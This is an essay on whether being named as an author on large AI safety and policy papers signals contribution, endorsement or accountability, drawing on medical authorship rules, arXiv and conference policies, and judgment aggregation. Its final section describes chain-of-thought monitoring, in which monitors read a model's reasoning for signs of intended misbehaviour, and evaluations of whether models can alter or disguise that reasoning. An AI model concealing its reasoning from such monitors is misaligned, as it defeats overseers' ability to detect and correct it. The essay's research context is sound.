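# Authorship as endorsement in large AI safety papers by university and laboratory researchers

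## What it means to be named as an author

Papers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, sometimes have twenty to sixty authors. These authors come from universities, independent institutes and frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these papers report experiments, while others recommend actions to governments or companies. When a paper makes recommendations, readers may wonder whether being named as an author means that a person contributed to the paper or that they agree with it, a question that rarely troubles readers of a chemistry journal.

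Suppose a paper recommends licences for developers of powerful AI systems and lists forty experts from several rival companies and a dozen universities as authors. A reader can't tell from the byline how many of them support the recommendation. All forty may want licences. Or three may have written the paper while the other thirty-seven supplied a paragraph or a round of comments, and some of them would have left the recommendation out.

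Naming someone as an author can imply three separate claims: that they did some of the work, that they agree with the text, and that they will answer for it. Anyone with access to the drafts could check the first claim. The third is a promise to explain, correct or take the blame for a false figure or an invented reference if someone finds one. Each claim can be true without the others. A research assistant may do most of the work and reject the conclusion, a professor who never saw a draft may agree with every word, and a company spokesperson answers for texts that she neither wrote nor necessarily believes.

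Readers of an ordinary research paper assume that all three claims are true of each person named, and this normally causes no problems. A chemist who publishes a boiling point did at least some of the measuring, believes the number, and will be expected to answer for it if other laboratories get a different one. Two physicists, Budker and Jackson Kimball (2018), suggest in *Rules for collaborative scientific writing* two questions for deciding who belongs on a paper: whether the person made a meaningful contribution, and whether they understand the whole well enough to "explain and defend it to colleagues". The second question indirectly tests for agreement, since few people can defend to colleagues a measurement they think is wrong.

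A few people draft an open letter, and others sign it, claiming only that they agree with it. Readers don't assume that these signatories helped write the text, and don't contact them about errors in it. A policy paper with forty authors has the byline of a research paper but often the content of an open letter, so readers could take being named as a sign that someone contributed to the work or only that they agree with it.

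### The medical editors' criteria

The best-known rules on who counts as an author come from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) first issued its definition in 1985, according to UKRIO's *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge*, a training exercise from the UK Research Integrity Office. Researchers in other fields have since borrowed it: Minhas (2021), in *Authorship Ethics*, reviewed sixteen empirical studies of authorship and found that most of them referred to the committee's criteria, including some from outside medicine. In its present form, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* asks every author to meet all four of these conditions:

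1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version to be published;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

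Under conditions 1 and 2, being named as an author means "I did some of this work", and the contribution must meet a minimum. Raising money, general supervision of a research group, or proofreading is not enough by itself. Condition 4 adds "I will answer for it", which covers more than the author's own share. Authors should be able to identify which colleague is responsible for which other part, and should trust those colleagues' integrity. The committee added this condition late. Lozano (2013), in *Ethics of using language editing services in an era of digital communication*, quotes the 2012 version, which had only three conditions, ending with final approval, although the US National Institutes of Health had already asked authors to assume responsibility for a study by 2007.

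That leaves "I agree with it", which has only condition 3 to rest on, and approval is weaker than agreement. An author can approve a text as the best that forty people were going to settle on and still think that its fifth section is wrong. In a clinical trial the gap rarely matters, because an author who approves a report that a drug lowers blood pressure, while believing that it doesn't, is close to committing fraud. "Governments should license AI developers" is another sort of sentence. Someone may doubt it, or prefer a milder version, and quite honestly want the paper published anyway. (Whether coauthors have to agree with every line is in dispute, and defenders of long author lists have an answer of their own.)

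These ICMJE rules mention endorsement in only one passage, which is about people who are not authors. An acknowledgment "may imply endorsement" of a study's data and conclusions by the person thanked, so the committee advises editors to require written permission from everyone the authors thank. If readers infer endorsement from an acknowledgment, they will probably infer at least as much from authorship.

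For large groups, the committee adds that members should ideally decide who will be an author before the work starts and confirm the list before submission. Each person listed should be able to take public responsibility for the work. Enforcement is weak, since the authors decide among themselves who qualifies, journal editors stay out of disputes, and the committee refers unresolved ones to the institutions where the work took place. Researchers also don't always know the rules. Minhas summarises a survey of research leaders in the health professions in which 58% identified the committee's criteria correctly and 14% thought that supervising or leading a team was enough for authorship.

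The criteria fit a policy paper awkwardly. Where there are no data, condition 1 shrinks to "conception or design", and it isn't obvious what counts as designing an argument. Whoever thought of the licensing scheme surely qualifies, but a lawyer who changed the recommendation by pointing out in a marginal comment that the scheme would be illegal in two countries may or may not. The Council of Science Editors, in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, reports growing concern about applying the four conditions to every discipline. It calls them "not always practical" and prefers a later proposal by McNutt and colleagues. Many fields have little guidance to fall back on. Lozano cites a count by Bošnjak and Marušić in which 53% of science journals had authorship guidelines, compared with 32% in the social sciences and 6% in the arts and humanities. AI policy papers draw on all of these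 fields.

Guest authorship means listing someone as an author who did too little to qualify. Writers on research ethics also speak of honorary and gift authorship, and Lozano separates the terms by motive. A guest author is a senior figure whose name is meant to impress reviewers and readers, a gift author is repaying a favour or being repaid for one, and an honorary author is listed for being head of department. In practice the motives are hard to tell apart, so "guest authorship" here covers all three. Ghost authorship is the reverse practice of leaving out someone who did qualify. Lozano's example is a medical paper written by a drug company's employees but published only under the names of people with no visible conflict of interest.

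Surveys find guest authorship common enough to worry about, but it is a fault only when being named as an author is meant as the first of the three claims. An open letter cannot have guest signatories, because signatories are only asked to sign. If thirty of the forty people named on the licensing paper read one draft and sent a few comments, whether the list is padded depends on which claim they meant to make by being named.

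### Contribution statements

Readers cannot tell from a byline alone which contributions earned each person a place on it, as ICMJE acknowledges, so some journals publish a contribution statement that sets out what each author did. The committee strongly encourages editors to adopt such a policy. It also acknowledges that a statement removes much of the ambiguity about who did what but does not settle how much a person must do, and how well, to count as an author.

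Many journals use a standard vocabulary for contribution statements, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT. It has fourteen roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it. People can hold more than one role and share roles with others.

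CRediT suits laboratory work well but is less informative for a position paper. Most of its fourteen roles would go unfilled, and a long list of authors would cluster under "conceptualization" and "review and editing". The second of those roles covers both a person who rebuilt the argument over six months and a person who returned a page of comments. A CRediT statement can specify what each author contributed, but none of its roles indicates that an author agrees with the paper or answers for it. To clarify those points, authors have to add something else, such as an authorship note explaining what being listed implies (for instance, that authors need not agree with every claim).

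### What arXiv and the conferences require

Most AI safety papers are posted on arXiv rather than published in medical journals. Researchers in computer science and physics use this server to share papers, usually before peer review. Some AI safety papers later appear at the main machine learning conferences.

According to arXiv's help page *Title and Abstract Fields*, the person who submits a paper must make sure that all the authors consent. If an author objects afterwards, arXiv does not adjudicate. Under the policy in *Authority Records*, the complaint goes to the submitter's institution, and arXiv waits for the findings. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically holds all coauthors jointly responsible for a paper's content, provided that they consented to being listed, and that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson,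 arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that adding an author without their knowledge is "a major academic misconduct". He would make an exception for physics collaborations with thousands of members, where arXiv would let the collaboration identify who was at fault. Sixty authors is far fewer, so presumably all sixty would share the penalty.

arXiv takes consent and accountability seriously, but leaves it to authors to say who did what. Under the rules in *Title and Abstract Fields*, a label such as "editor" or "appendix author" has to go in a separate comments field, while the person's name goes in the main author list. As a result, someone who finds the licensing paper through a search sees forty names listed as equals.

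Under the rules on the same help page, authors who misrepresent their employer face permanent suspension. This matters for people who write in a personal capacity rather than for their employer. A researcher at a frontier laboratory who does so will usually still have the laboratory's name printed beside her own, and unless a note explains the arrangement, readers may well conclude that the company supports the paper's recommendation.

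Conferences also give authors duties, none of which concerns whether they believe the paper. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) requires every author, in its main track handbook, to keep a public profile with current affiliations, which the organisers use to detect conflicts of interest. It also holds authors fully responsible for all of a paper's content, including the figures and references. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires qualified authors to review other people's submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instructs researchers, in its code of ethics, to report competing interests, including those from their funding.

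Even for position papers, which argue for a view or a policy and report little or no new experiment, NeurIPS has authors vouch for having written the argument rather than for believing it. NeurIPS and ICML now run separate tracks for these papers, and both distinguish arguing for what should be done from reporting advances already made. In March, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would put greater emphasis on how well authors argue their position. According to *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, it also requires that human authors write the paper substantially themselves, use AI tools only for copy-editing and similar tasks, and attest to this. Reviewers judge whether the argument is good, which does not depend on how many authors it has.

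A consensus paper is a position paper that its authors present as their shared view, or as the view of a whole field. The number of authors therefore matters more, because readers are meant to consider how many people hold the view as well as the reasoning for it. A consensus paper has the same format as other position papers and is distinguished by its title, abstract and publicity.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv staff announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that position papers and review articles in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. They did this because of the volume of submissions. Language models had made papers without new results quick to write, and arXiv told 404 Media and other outlets that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, though moderators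 had let some through at their discretion, and it still welcomes research papers on the social effects of technology. 404 Media adds that, for review articles, moderators had favoured work of academic interest from known researchers.

arXiv's change applies only to computer science, and its effect depends largely on whether a moderator classes a paper as research or as a position. But a forty-author policy paper that arXiv would once have posted within days may now have to wait for a conference's decision, or appear on an institute's own website, where its authors can set their own rules for the byline.

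Because the rules contain so little about agreement, people who write and read these papers hold three views of what the names mean. The first is that a long author list records real work by many people, and readers should infer nothing more from it. The second is that these papers are joint statements, which researchers sign together to show the public that rival institutions agree, and that they should be written and read that way. The third is that a small group manufactures consensus by settling on a contested opinion and then collecting enough names to make it pass for the judgement of the field.

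## The view that long author lists record real work

Defenders of long author lists say the lists are long because the papers cover many topics. Their case is easiest to see in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposes that independent auditors should see the confidential records and systems of frontier laboratories and check whether the companies' safety and security claims are true. The paper is more than a hundred pages long and has forty-eight authors, who list affiliations with twenty-seven organisations, none of them a frontier laboratory.

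One person probably couldn't write the whole paper well before it went out of date. It covers who oversees the accountants that audit public companies, which AI risks insurers want to exclude from their policies, and how a law that shields developers from lawsuits could backfire. It also covers how countries check compliance with an arms treaty without exposing each other's secrets, how to account for the computing power in a data centre, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing the data.

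Brundage could have published under his own name and thanked the other forty-seven at the back. That would have hidden their work, and an acknowledgement does little for a young researcher's career. It would also have hidden their interests. Two authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, and the paper recommends that governments require explicit insurance cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. Five more work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI systems, and the paper calls for the supply of auditors to grow quickly. Readers can weigh those facts only because the names and affiliations are on the first page. Lozano's example of a ghostwritten medical paper shows what can happen when contributors are not named.

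*Consortium Authorship* describes how the scale and complexity of large projects in other fields also undermine the assumption that an author is someone who writes the text. A specialist who corrects the section on insurance has done real work on the paper even if she wrote none of it, and on this view the byline records such work.

### The note on the first page

Brundage and colleagues state this view in an authorship note. They write that every listed author contributed "significant writing, research, and/or review for one or more sections". Because the sections cover many empirical and normative topics, being listed does not entail "endorsement of all claims in the paper", except for Miles Brundage, the corresponding author. They add that listing an author does not imply that the author's employer endorses the paper.

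So all forty-eight authors claim to have done some of the work, though work on a single section is enough. Only Brundage claims to agree with everything. The note contains no promise to answer for errors, unless one reads it into the words "corresponding author".

A note like Brundage's lets contributors receive credit without appearing to endorse a paper's conclusion. *Against Authorship*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a researcher who rejects a paper's conclusion even though one of its main ideas, or part of its analysis, came from her. Leaving her out denies her credit, and listing her without such a note makes her look as if she agrees.

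The article *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of naming authors: allocating credit, constructing a speaker (someone whose statement the text is), helping readers judge credibility, supporting accountability, and creating an intellectual marketplace. On this account, forty-eight people share the credit for *Frontier AI Auditing*, but the text as a whole has one speaker. Credibility is harder to separate from the list of names, because a reader who sees Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, on it may well trust the paper more, whatever the footnote says about endorsement.

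The note's wording also leaves unclear how much an author disagrees. An author who doesn't endorse *all* claims may dislike one sentence in an appendix or think the central recommendation is a mistake. The second kind is presumably rarer, since few people volunteer for months of work on a proposal they oppose, but readers can't tell from the note how many of each there are.

### Earlier versions of the note

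Much of this wording is older. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by fifty-nine authors on how AI developers could give outsiders evidence for their claims, used very similar wording. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which has twenty-four authors and proposes regulating the most capable models, used a variant. The shortest version is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that also has twenty-four authors.

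| Note | Work that earns a place | Who endorses everything | Reason for not assuming endorsement | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | "substantive ideas and/or work", such as writing, research or review for a section; for some, also a workshop or discussions | the five corresponding authors | the ways in which people contributed | no mention |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | "substantive ideas and/or work", such as writing, editing, detailed feedback or a workshop on the draft | nobody | the size of the group | no implied endorsement |
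| Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | no general rule; two lead authors and two core contributors | nobody | the number of authors | no mention |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | "significant" writing, research or review for at least one section | the one corresponding author | the range of topics | no implied endorsement |

Brundage, Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe are listed as authors on the 2020, 2023 and 2026 papers, and Robert Trager is listed on the last three papers in the table. The formula probably spread between papers because they shared these authors.

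The reasons in the fourth column have different implications. If the reason is the size of the group, readers should expect ordinary disagreement, because twenty-four people rarely agree on thirty pages of policy. If it is the range of topics, an insurance specialist who doesn't endorse the cryptography may only be admitting that she can't judge it, which needn't worry anyone. But that reason applies only to the specialised parts. Every *Frontier AI Auditing* author could have an opinion on whether frontier laboratories should submit to outside audits at all, so the range of topics doesn't justify leaving readers to guess what each of them thinks about it.

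Brundage and colleagues disclosed more in 2020. They explain in an appendix that they wrote their report "in a semi-modular fashion": experts drafted subsections on what they knew, then revised them as other authors and outside reviewers commented and as the report's framing changed. They admit that it was difficult to ensure that every author fully supported all the content throughout this process, and they added footnotes on process and attribution where they thought it appropriate.

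The third column shows a bigger change. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave six people special credit for shaping the paper, three of them for writing as well. Yet none of the six, not even the two corresponding authors, commits to endorsing the whole paper. The same is true of the lead authors at Carnegie. Both papers are full of sentences that begin with "we propose" or "we recommend", but readers can't identify one person who endorses all of them. In 2026 the exception for Brundage again gives readers such a person, compared with five in 2020.

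### Publishing what one does not believe

All four notes depend on the idea that a person can honestly put her name to a paper containing claims she doesn't believe. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, defend the stronger claim that a scientist may publish the main result of her own paper without believing it. Philosophers have proposed various rules for ordinary assertion, such as that people should say only what is true, only what they have good reason to believe, or at least only what they do believe. Dang and Bright argue that none of these rules suits the results scientists announce to other scientists.

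Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays were made of neutral pairs of charged particles. The leading theory was that they were pulses in the aether, the medium then thought to carry light. Bragg knew that experiments by his critic Charles Barkla counted against him. In a private letter of 1910 he called his neutral pair the best model available for the moment and wrote, "I have no right to claim more." He turned out to be wrong. In 1912 physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which convinced them that X-rays were waves. But his papers had drawn other physicists into the subject, and he and Barkla both later won Nobel Prizes for work on X-rays.

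Dang and Bright argue more generally that science benefits when researchers pursue rival theories. Since at most one of the rivals can be true, a rule against publishing falsehoods would silence most of these researchers. Many past results on hard problems have also turned out to be false, so a scientist who knows this history and reasons honestly may well doubt her own latest finding. Requiring her to believe it before she publishes would therefore reward ignorance or arrogance. Dang and Bright suggest a more modest rule. A researcher may publish her conclusion if it would be justified on their own by her study, done by the proper methods of her field, and the literature the field expects her to have consulted, even if everything else she knows makes her doubt it.

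If Bragg could publish his own theory in this spirit, an insurance specialist can surely join a paper whose cryptography she has no view on. But this does not settle the matter for *Frontier AI Auditing*, because Dang and Bright restrict their argument to what scientists tell each other. They treat statements aimed at policymakers as a separate kind of testimony, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which are "properly held to a different standard". Five of the eight recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* address policymakers or governments, at least in part.

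The restriction makes sense because Bragg's readers were physicists who could test his theory, and they did so within a few years. An official who adopts a recommendation has no similar way to test it, and may be relying on the authors' confidence because she can't check the reasoning. In Nautilus' *How to Make Sense of Contradictory Science Papers*, Dang and Bright use the example of face masks, where a policy debate could draw on hundreds of studies with conflicting findings. Nobody in that debate had to treat a single paper as advice, but a long paper on auditing with its own table of next steps for governments gives officials reason to do so.

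The defence works for the paper's technical sections, where the authors suggest methods for other researchers to try, but not for the sentences that begin with "policymakers should". It may also work for a position paper that readers treat only as an argument, because several philosophers whom Dang and Bright cite think that one may put forward a philosophical view without believing it.

### When coauthors vote

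For papers with several authors, Dang and Bright refer readers to other work, some of it their own. That work draws on judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' opinions on connected statements into one set of statements. The philosophers who apply it to science distinguish what a group of coauthors believes from what it reports. They argue that a paper is a report, and that coauthors can agree on a report without agreeing on everything in it.

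Suppose an engineer, an accountant and a lawyer write a paper together. They agree that governments should require audits of frontier laboratories within two years if and only if auditors can detect a safety problem that a company is hiding and enough qualified auditors will be available by then. Their opinions differ as follows.

| | Auditors can detect hidden problems | Enough auditors will be available | Governments should require audits |
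|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | yes | no | no |
| Accountant | no | yes | no |
| Lawyer | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three authors holds consistent views, but if they decide every statement by majority vote, their paper will accept both premises and reject the conclusion that all three agree follows from them. If they vote only on the premises and adopt the conclusion that follows, the paper will recommend compulsory audits, although two of the three oppose them.

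A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do all of the following for connected statements like these:

- cope with every combination of individually consistent opinions;
- give each author the same weight;
- treat each statement in the same way;
- reach a verdict on every statement;
- never contradict itself.

Coauthors therefore have to give something up. They could print only what everyone accepts, but then the engineer, the accountant and the lawyer could say only that the case for audits depends on the two conditions, not whether either condition holds or whether governments should require audits. Or they could let each specialist decide the claims in her own subject, as they might when experts draft the sections. Franz Dietrich and List show in *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* that, under plausible conditions,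 giving such rights to two or more people conflicts with the principle that a group should accept whatever all its members accept. Suppose the lawyer leaves the project. The engineer decides that auditors can detect hidden problems, and the accountant decides that there will be enough auditors. Together, these decisions commit them to a recommendation that both reject.

The philosophers themselves propose a majority vote on each statement, with no joint paper if the results contradict each other. They don't insist on a literal vote. Coauthors can discuss the draft for as long as they like, provided a majority supports each claim at the end, and anyone who can't accept the result can leave. In 2008 nearly a third of the roughly 600 physicists in a collaboration at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, refused to sign a preprint on puzzling extra particles.

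The effect is much stronger with forty-eight authors, who could nearly agree on every point even if few of them endorsed the whole paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* contains eight design principles for audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each principle is rejected by five authors, and that no author rejects more than one. Forty-three of the forty-eight then support each principle, but only eight accept all of them.

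This is a good argument for including the sentence "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all claims", but a much worse one for saying nothing more about endorsement, because under majority rule a reader at least knows that most of the authors support each claim. None of the four notes gives that assurance. The wording of the 2026 note would allow a recommendation that only Brundage supports. That is surely not the case, but the authors could easily have ruled it out by circulating a list of the main claims and reporting how many authors accept each one.

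### Who answers for the whole

The philosophers of science Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg have a different worry about papers with many specialised authors. They study what they call radical collaboration, where so many people with different training work on a project that it is hard to track who contributed what. The specialists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on which mistakes they most want to avoid. An engineer might call a detection method ready if it catches 90% of hidden problems, while a lawyer who wants to write it into a statute might require 99%. If each privately sets a standard for her own section, nobody has chosen one for the whole paper, and there may be nobody who can defend the result.

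*Frontier AI Auditing* does have an author who is answerable for the whole paper. Brundage accepts every claim in it, including those in the passage on zero-knowledge proofs, whether or not he drafted them. A critic who thinks that two sections rest on incompatible standards can therefore ask him. Governments have used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023, had dozens of contributors, but according to Pouget and colleagues its chair, Bengio, had full editorial control.

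This reply is better than its critics might expect, because one person with control of a text can make and defend the kind of decisions that worry Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg. But agreeing to answer for a cryptographic claim doesn't enable Brundage to explain it. When a reader finds a mistake there, Brundage will have to pass the question to whoever wrote or reviewed the passage, and the note doesn't identify that person. Medical editors address this in their criteria by asking every author to know which colleague is responsible for which part.

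In "Creating a responsible authorship culture in science", an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a team of scholars, scientists and journal editors argues that everyone who claims the credit of authorship must also accept accountability for the research (reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). On that principle, forty-seven people can't take credit for the paper and leave Brundage to answer the complaints about it. A defender could reply that each of the forty-seven remains accountable for her own section, which seems fair, but each would then have to say which section is hers.

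For the 2023 and 2024 papers the reply isn't available at all, because neither group named anyone who accepts the whole text.

### Whether reviewing one section is enough

Under the 2026 note, someone can become an author by doing "significant" review of a single section. The medical editors would not normally accept that reviewer as an author, because they ask for a substantial contribution as well as critical review, and a reviewer's comments count as a substantial contribution only if they changed the analysis. The reviewer might also fail Budker and Jackson Kimball's test, since she may not be able to defend the whole paper.

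Researchers writing AI policy papers may use a looser standard of authorship if they announce it. They have announced one, but not clearly enough for a reader to apply. In 2020, reviewing a section could qualify someone as an author, yet Brundage and colleagues also thanked outside reviewers for commenting on "specific portions of the report", which sounds like much the same work. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues counted "detailed feedback" towards authorship but thanked thirty-five other people by name for "feedback and input". They evidently distinguished between the two, but the word "detailed" is the only published indication of how.

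The authorship wording in *Frontier AI Auditing* depends on the word "significant". The essayist in BSPS distrusts that word in authorship rules because its meaning usually shifts to suit senior researchers. Two pages of comments may count as significant from a well-known professor but earn a doctoral student only a thank-you. Only evidence about what the named authors did could show whether anything like that happened here, but the wording wouldn't have prevented it.

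The voting argument is another reason to be strict about who counts as an author. Its proponents want every author to have an equal say over every claim, and they accept that if it seems wrong for a team's undergraduates to be able to outvote its professors, perhaps the undergraduates should not have been authors. Similarly, if thirty reviewers who each read one section should not be able to outvote the handful of people who wrote the paper, the reviewers probably belong in the acknowledgements.

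A reasonable test for authorship is whether the section would have reached a different conclusion, or contained a serious error, without the reviewer. A cryptographer who discovers that a proposed proof can't do what the draft claims, and works out what it can do, meets that test even if the work takes only an afternoon. Someone who finds the same section sound and suggests three references has helped, but doesn't meet it. The 2026 note could cover both kinds of contribution.

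## The view that these papers are joint statements, and should be

Some people who defend long author lists care more about whether a reviewer agrees with the paper than about how much she changed a section. They think the names on a policy paper serve the same purpose as the signatures on an open letter, so the paper should be short, state its recommendations plainly, and list only people who will defend those recommendations in public.

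### What a signature is good for

An official who can't judge a technical argument can still see who accepts it. How much she learns from the names depends on why people signed. A laboratory researcher who publicly asks developers to give up a profitable training method risks trouble with her employer, so she probably means it. A professor who asks governments to fund more research in his own subject may be just as sincere, but he would have a reason to sign even if he weren't. The official also learns less from the names if everyone on the list took their opinion from the same two colleagues.

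Signatures can also change what rival companies expect of each other. Suppose two frontier laboratories must each choose between a careful training method, which keeps their models easy to oversee, and a faster one. Each would choose the careful method if it could count on the other to do the same. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice.

| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
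|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. The careful method is worth 4*p* on average, and the fast one is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so the careful method is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that each put the chance at a half will both choose speed and get 2, although both would get 4 if both were careful. If leading researchers at each company then sign a paper in favour of the careful method, and each company's estimate rises to three-quarters, both should switch. A private assurance could also raise the estimates, but with a public list each company also knows that the other has seen the names.

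This argument fails if the companies have more to gain by cheating. If being the only fast company is worth 5 instead of 3, being fast is worth 3*p* + 2 on average. That is more than the 4*p* that being careful is worth, however likely the rival is to be careful. The companies would then need a law, or a contract with penalties. Signatures might help to persuade legislators, but they wouldn't change what either company does in the meantime.

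A signatory also puts her reputation behind the text. If she later does the opposite of what it recommends, journalists and colleagues can quote it back at her. That threat is weak if the text is vague, and it matters most for people with the authority to carry out the recommendations. An authorship note like the one on *Frontier AI Auditing* removes most of the threat, because nobody can accuse an author of abandoning a recommendation she never claimed to accept.

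### The consensus paper of 2023

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in October 2023, warns that AI could damage whole societies, that people could misuse it, and that humans could permanently lose control of autonomous systems. The first line of the abstract calls it a "short consensus paper". Its twenty-four authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Both could have contributed ideas about social harms, but their fame would also have helped the paper reach people who don't read about machine learning.

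The authors' institutions publicised the paper as a joint statement. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, announced a "consensus paper" by "top AI experts" including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, and stressed that the experts came from the US, China, the EU, the UK and elsewhere. In *Sheila McIlraith co-authors consensus paper on AI risks and governance*, the University of Toronto Robotics Institute described McIlraith as one of "24 international AI experts". It said the authors wanted major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and wanted national and international institutions to enforce standards.

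In May 2024, *Science* published a revised version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues under a new title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and with a twenty-fifth author, the computer scientist Trevor Darrell. The revised preprint's abstract still describes a "short consensus paper", but a few lines earlier it refers to "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The twenty-five authors presumably mean that they agree with one another but that researchers in general don't. A reader who sees only the words "consensus paper" in a university's announcement could easily think that researchers in general do agree.

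Most of these authors were university professors. They could tell officials what they thought, and because they came from a range of countries, the list was more informative than twenty-four names from one department. But they had no power to change a company's research budget, so we can't learn from this paper whether signing commits anyone. A later paper with many authors from frontier laboratories is a better test.

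### The front page of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the steps are mostly in ordinary language, a person or an automated monitor can read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argues that this monitoring is imperfect but valuable, and that developers could lose it by changing how they train or build their models.

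The front page lists forty-one authors in four groups. Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research are equal first authors. Eighteen names follow in alphabetical order. Three equal senior authors come next, one from each of the best-known frontier laboratories: Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Another eighteen names, also alphabetical, complete the list. The authors gave the following affiliations.

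| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 2 |
| AI Futures Project, Amazon, Center for AI Safety, Magic, Meta, METR, Scale AI, Truthful AI (with UC Berkeley), University of Montreal (with Mila) | 1 each |

More than half of them, twenty-two, work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and only two list a university affiliation. Some are senior enough to influence what their companies do. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. But Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning models from four developers as examples, and two of those, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, have nobody on the list. If the names are meant to reassure rivals about each other, they cover only some of the rivals.

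A separate list of four "expert endorsers" appears below the abstract: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Hinton coauthored the 2023 paper but only endorsed this one. Bowman had coauthored seven of the works in the reference list, so he was not an outsider and knew the subject at least as well as many of the authors.

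A separate list of endorsers suggests that the authors did more than agree, but Korbak and colleagues don't explain what. They include no contribution statement and give no reason for dividing thirty-six of the authors into two alphabetical blocks. In a talk four months later, Korbak said that he had written the paper with Balesni, and that Baker, Mikulik and Shah had advised them (Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*). He didn't say how the other thirty-six authors joined, whether they could change the text, or how the group settled disagreements.

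A footnote on the front page of Korbak and colleagues' paper says that it gives "the views of the individual authors", which their institutions do not necessarily share. Taken literally, this means that all forty-one authors endorse the whole paper, each in a personal capacity. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, warn readers not to assume that every author of their paper accepts every claim in it.

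Their employers have been less careful to keep the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute's website lists the paper by Korbak and colleagues as its own research, and Scale AI's includes it among the company's papers, although only one author worked there. Both websites merge the two alphabetical blocks of names into one, which removes whatever distinction the front page was making.

### The requests, and what the developers did

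Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to do three things:

- develop evaluations of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning;
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models;
- consider the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

These requests are mild. Developers may stop publishing an evaluation if they find it has no safety value for them. If monitorability falls during training, they "might prefer" an earlier version of the model, but they might also accept a small loss in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour. A company could adopt a design with no readable reasoning and still comply, as long as it had considered the decision and recorded it in the system card.

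The authors give a respectable reason for this caution. A firm promise to protect chains of thought in their present form might rule out a safety method that works better, such as training the reasoning itself. Researchers from competing companies may also have found a mild text easier to sign, though nothing in the paper shows that anyone asked for softer wording. Either way, a promise to consider something is hard to break, so the authors risked little by signing.

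There is more public evidence for OpenAI than for any other company. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of evaluations in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The research paper behind them, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes three types of test and a new way of scoring the results. This work is close to what the signatories of the July paper had asked for, and two of them, Baker and Pachocki, are among its authors.

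OpenAI began publishing a related score in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to report how often a model can alter its chain of thought when instructed, which was 0.3% of the time for long chains. A low figure is good news, because a model that can't steer its reasoning will probably struggle to disguise it. Researchers from OpenAI and three universities also released the tests behind the score and ran them on more than thirteen models, including some from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Rival developers can therefore use the same measure, a hope expressed in the July paper.

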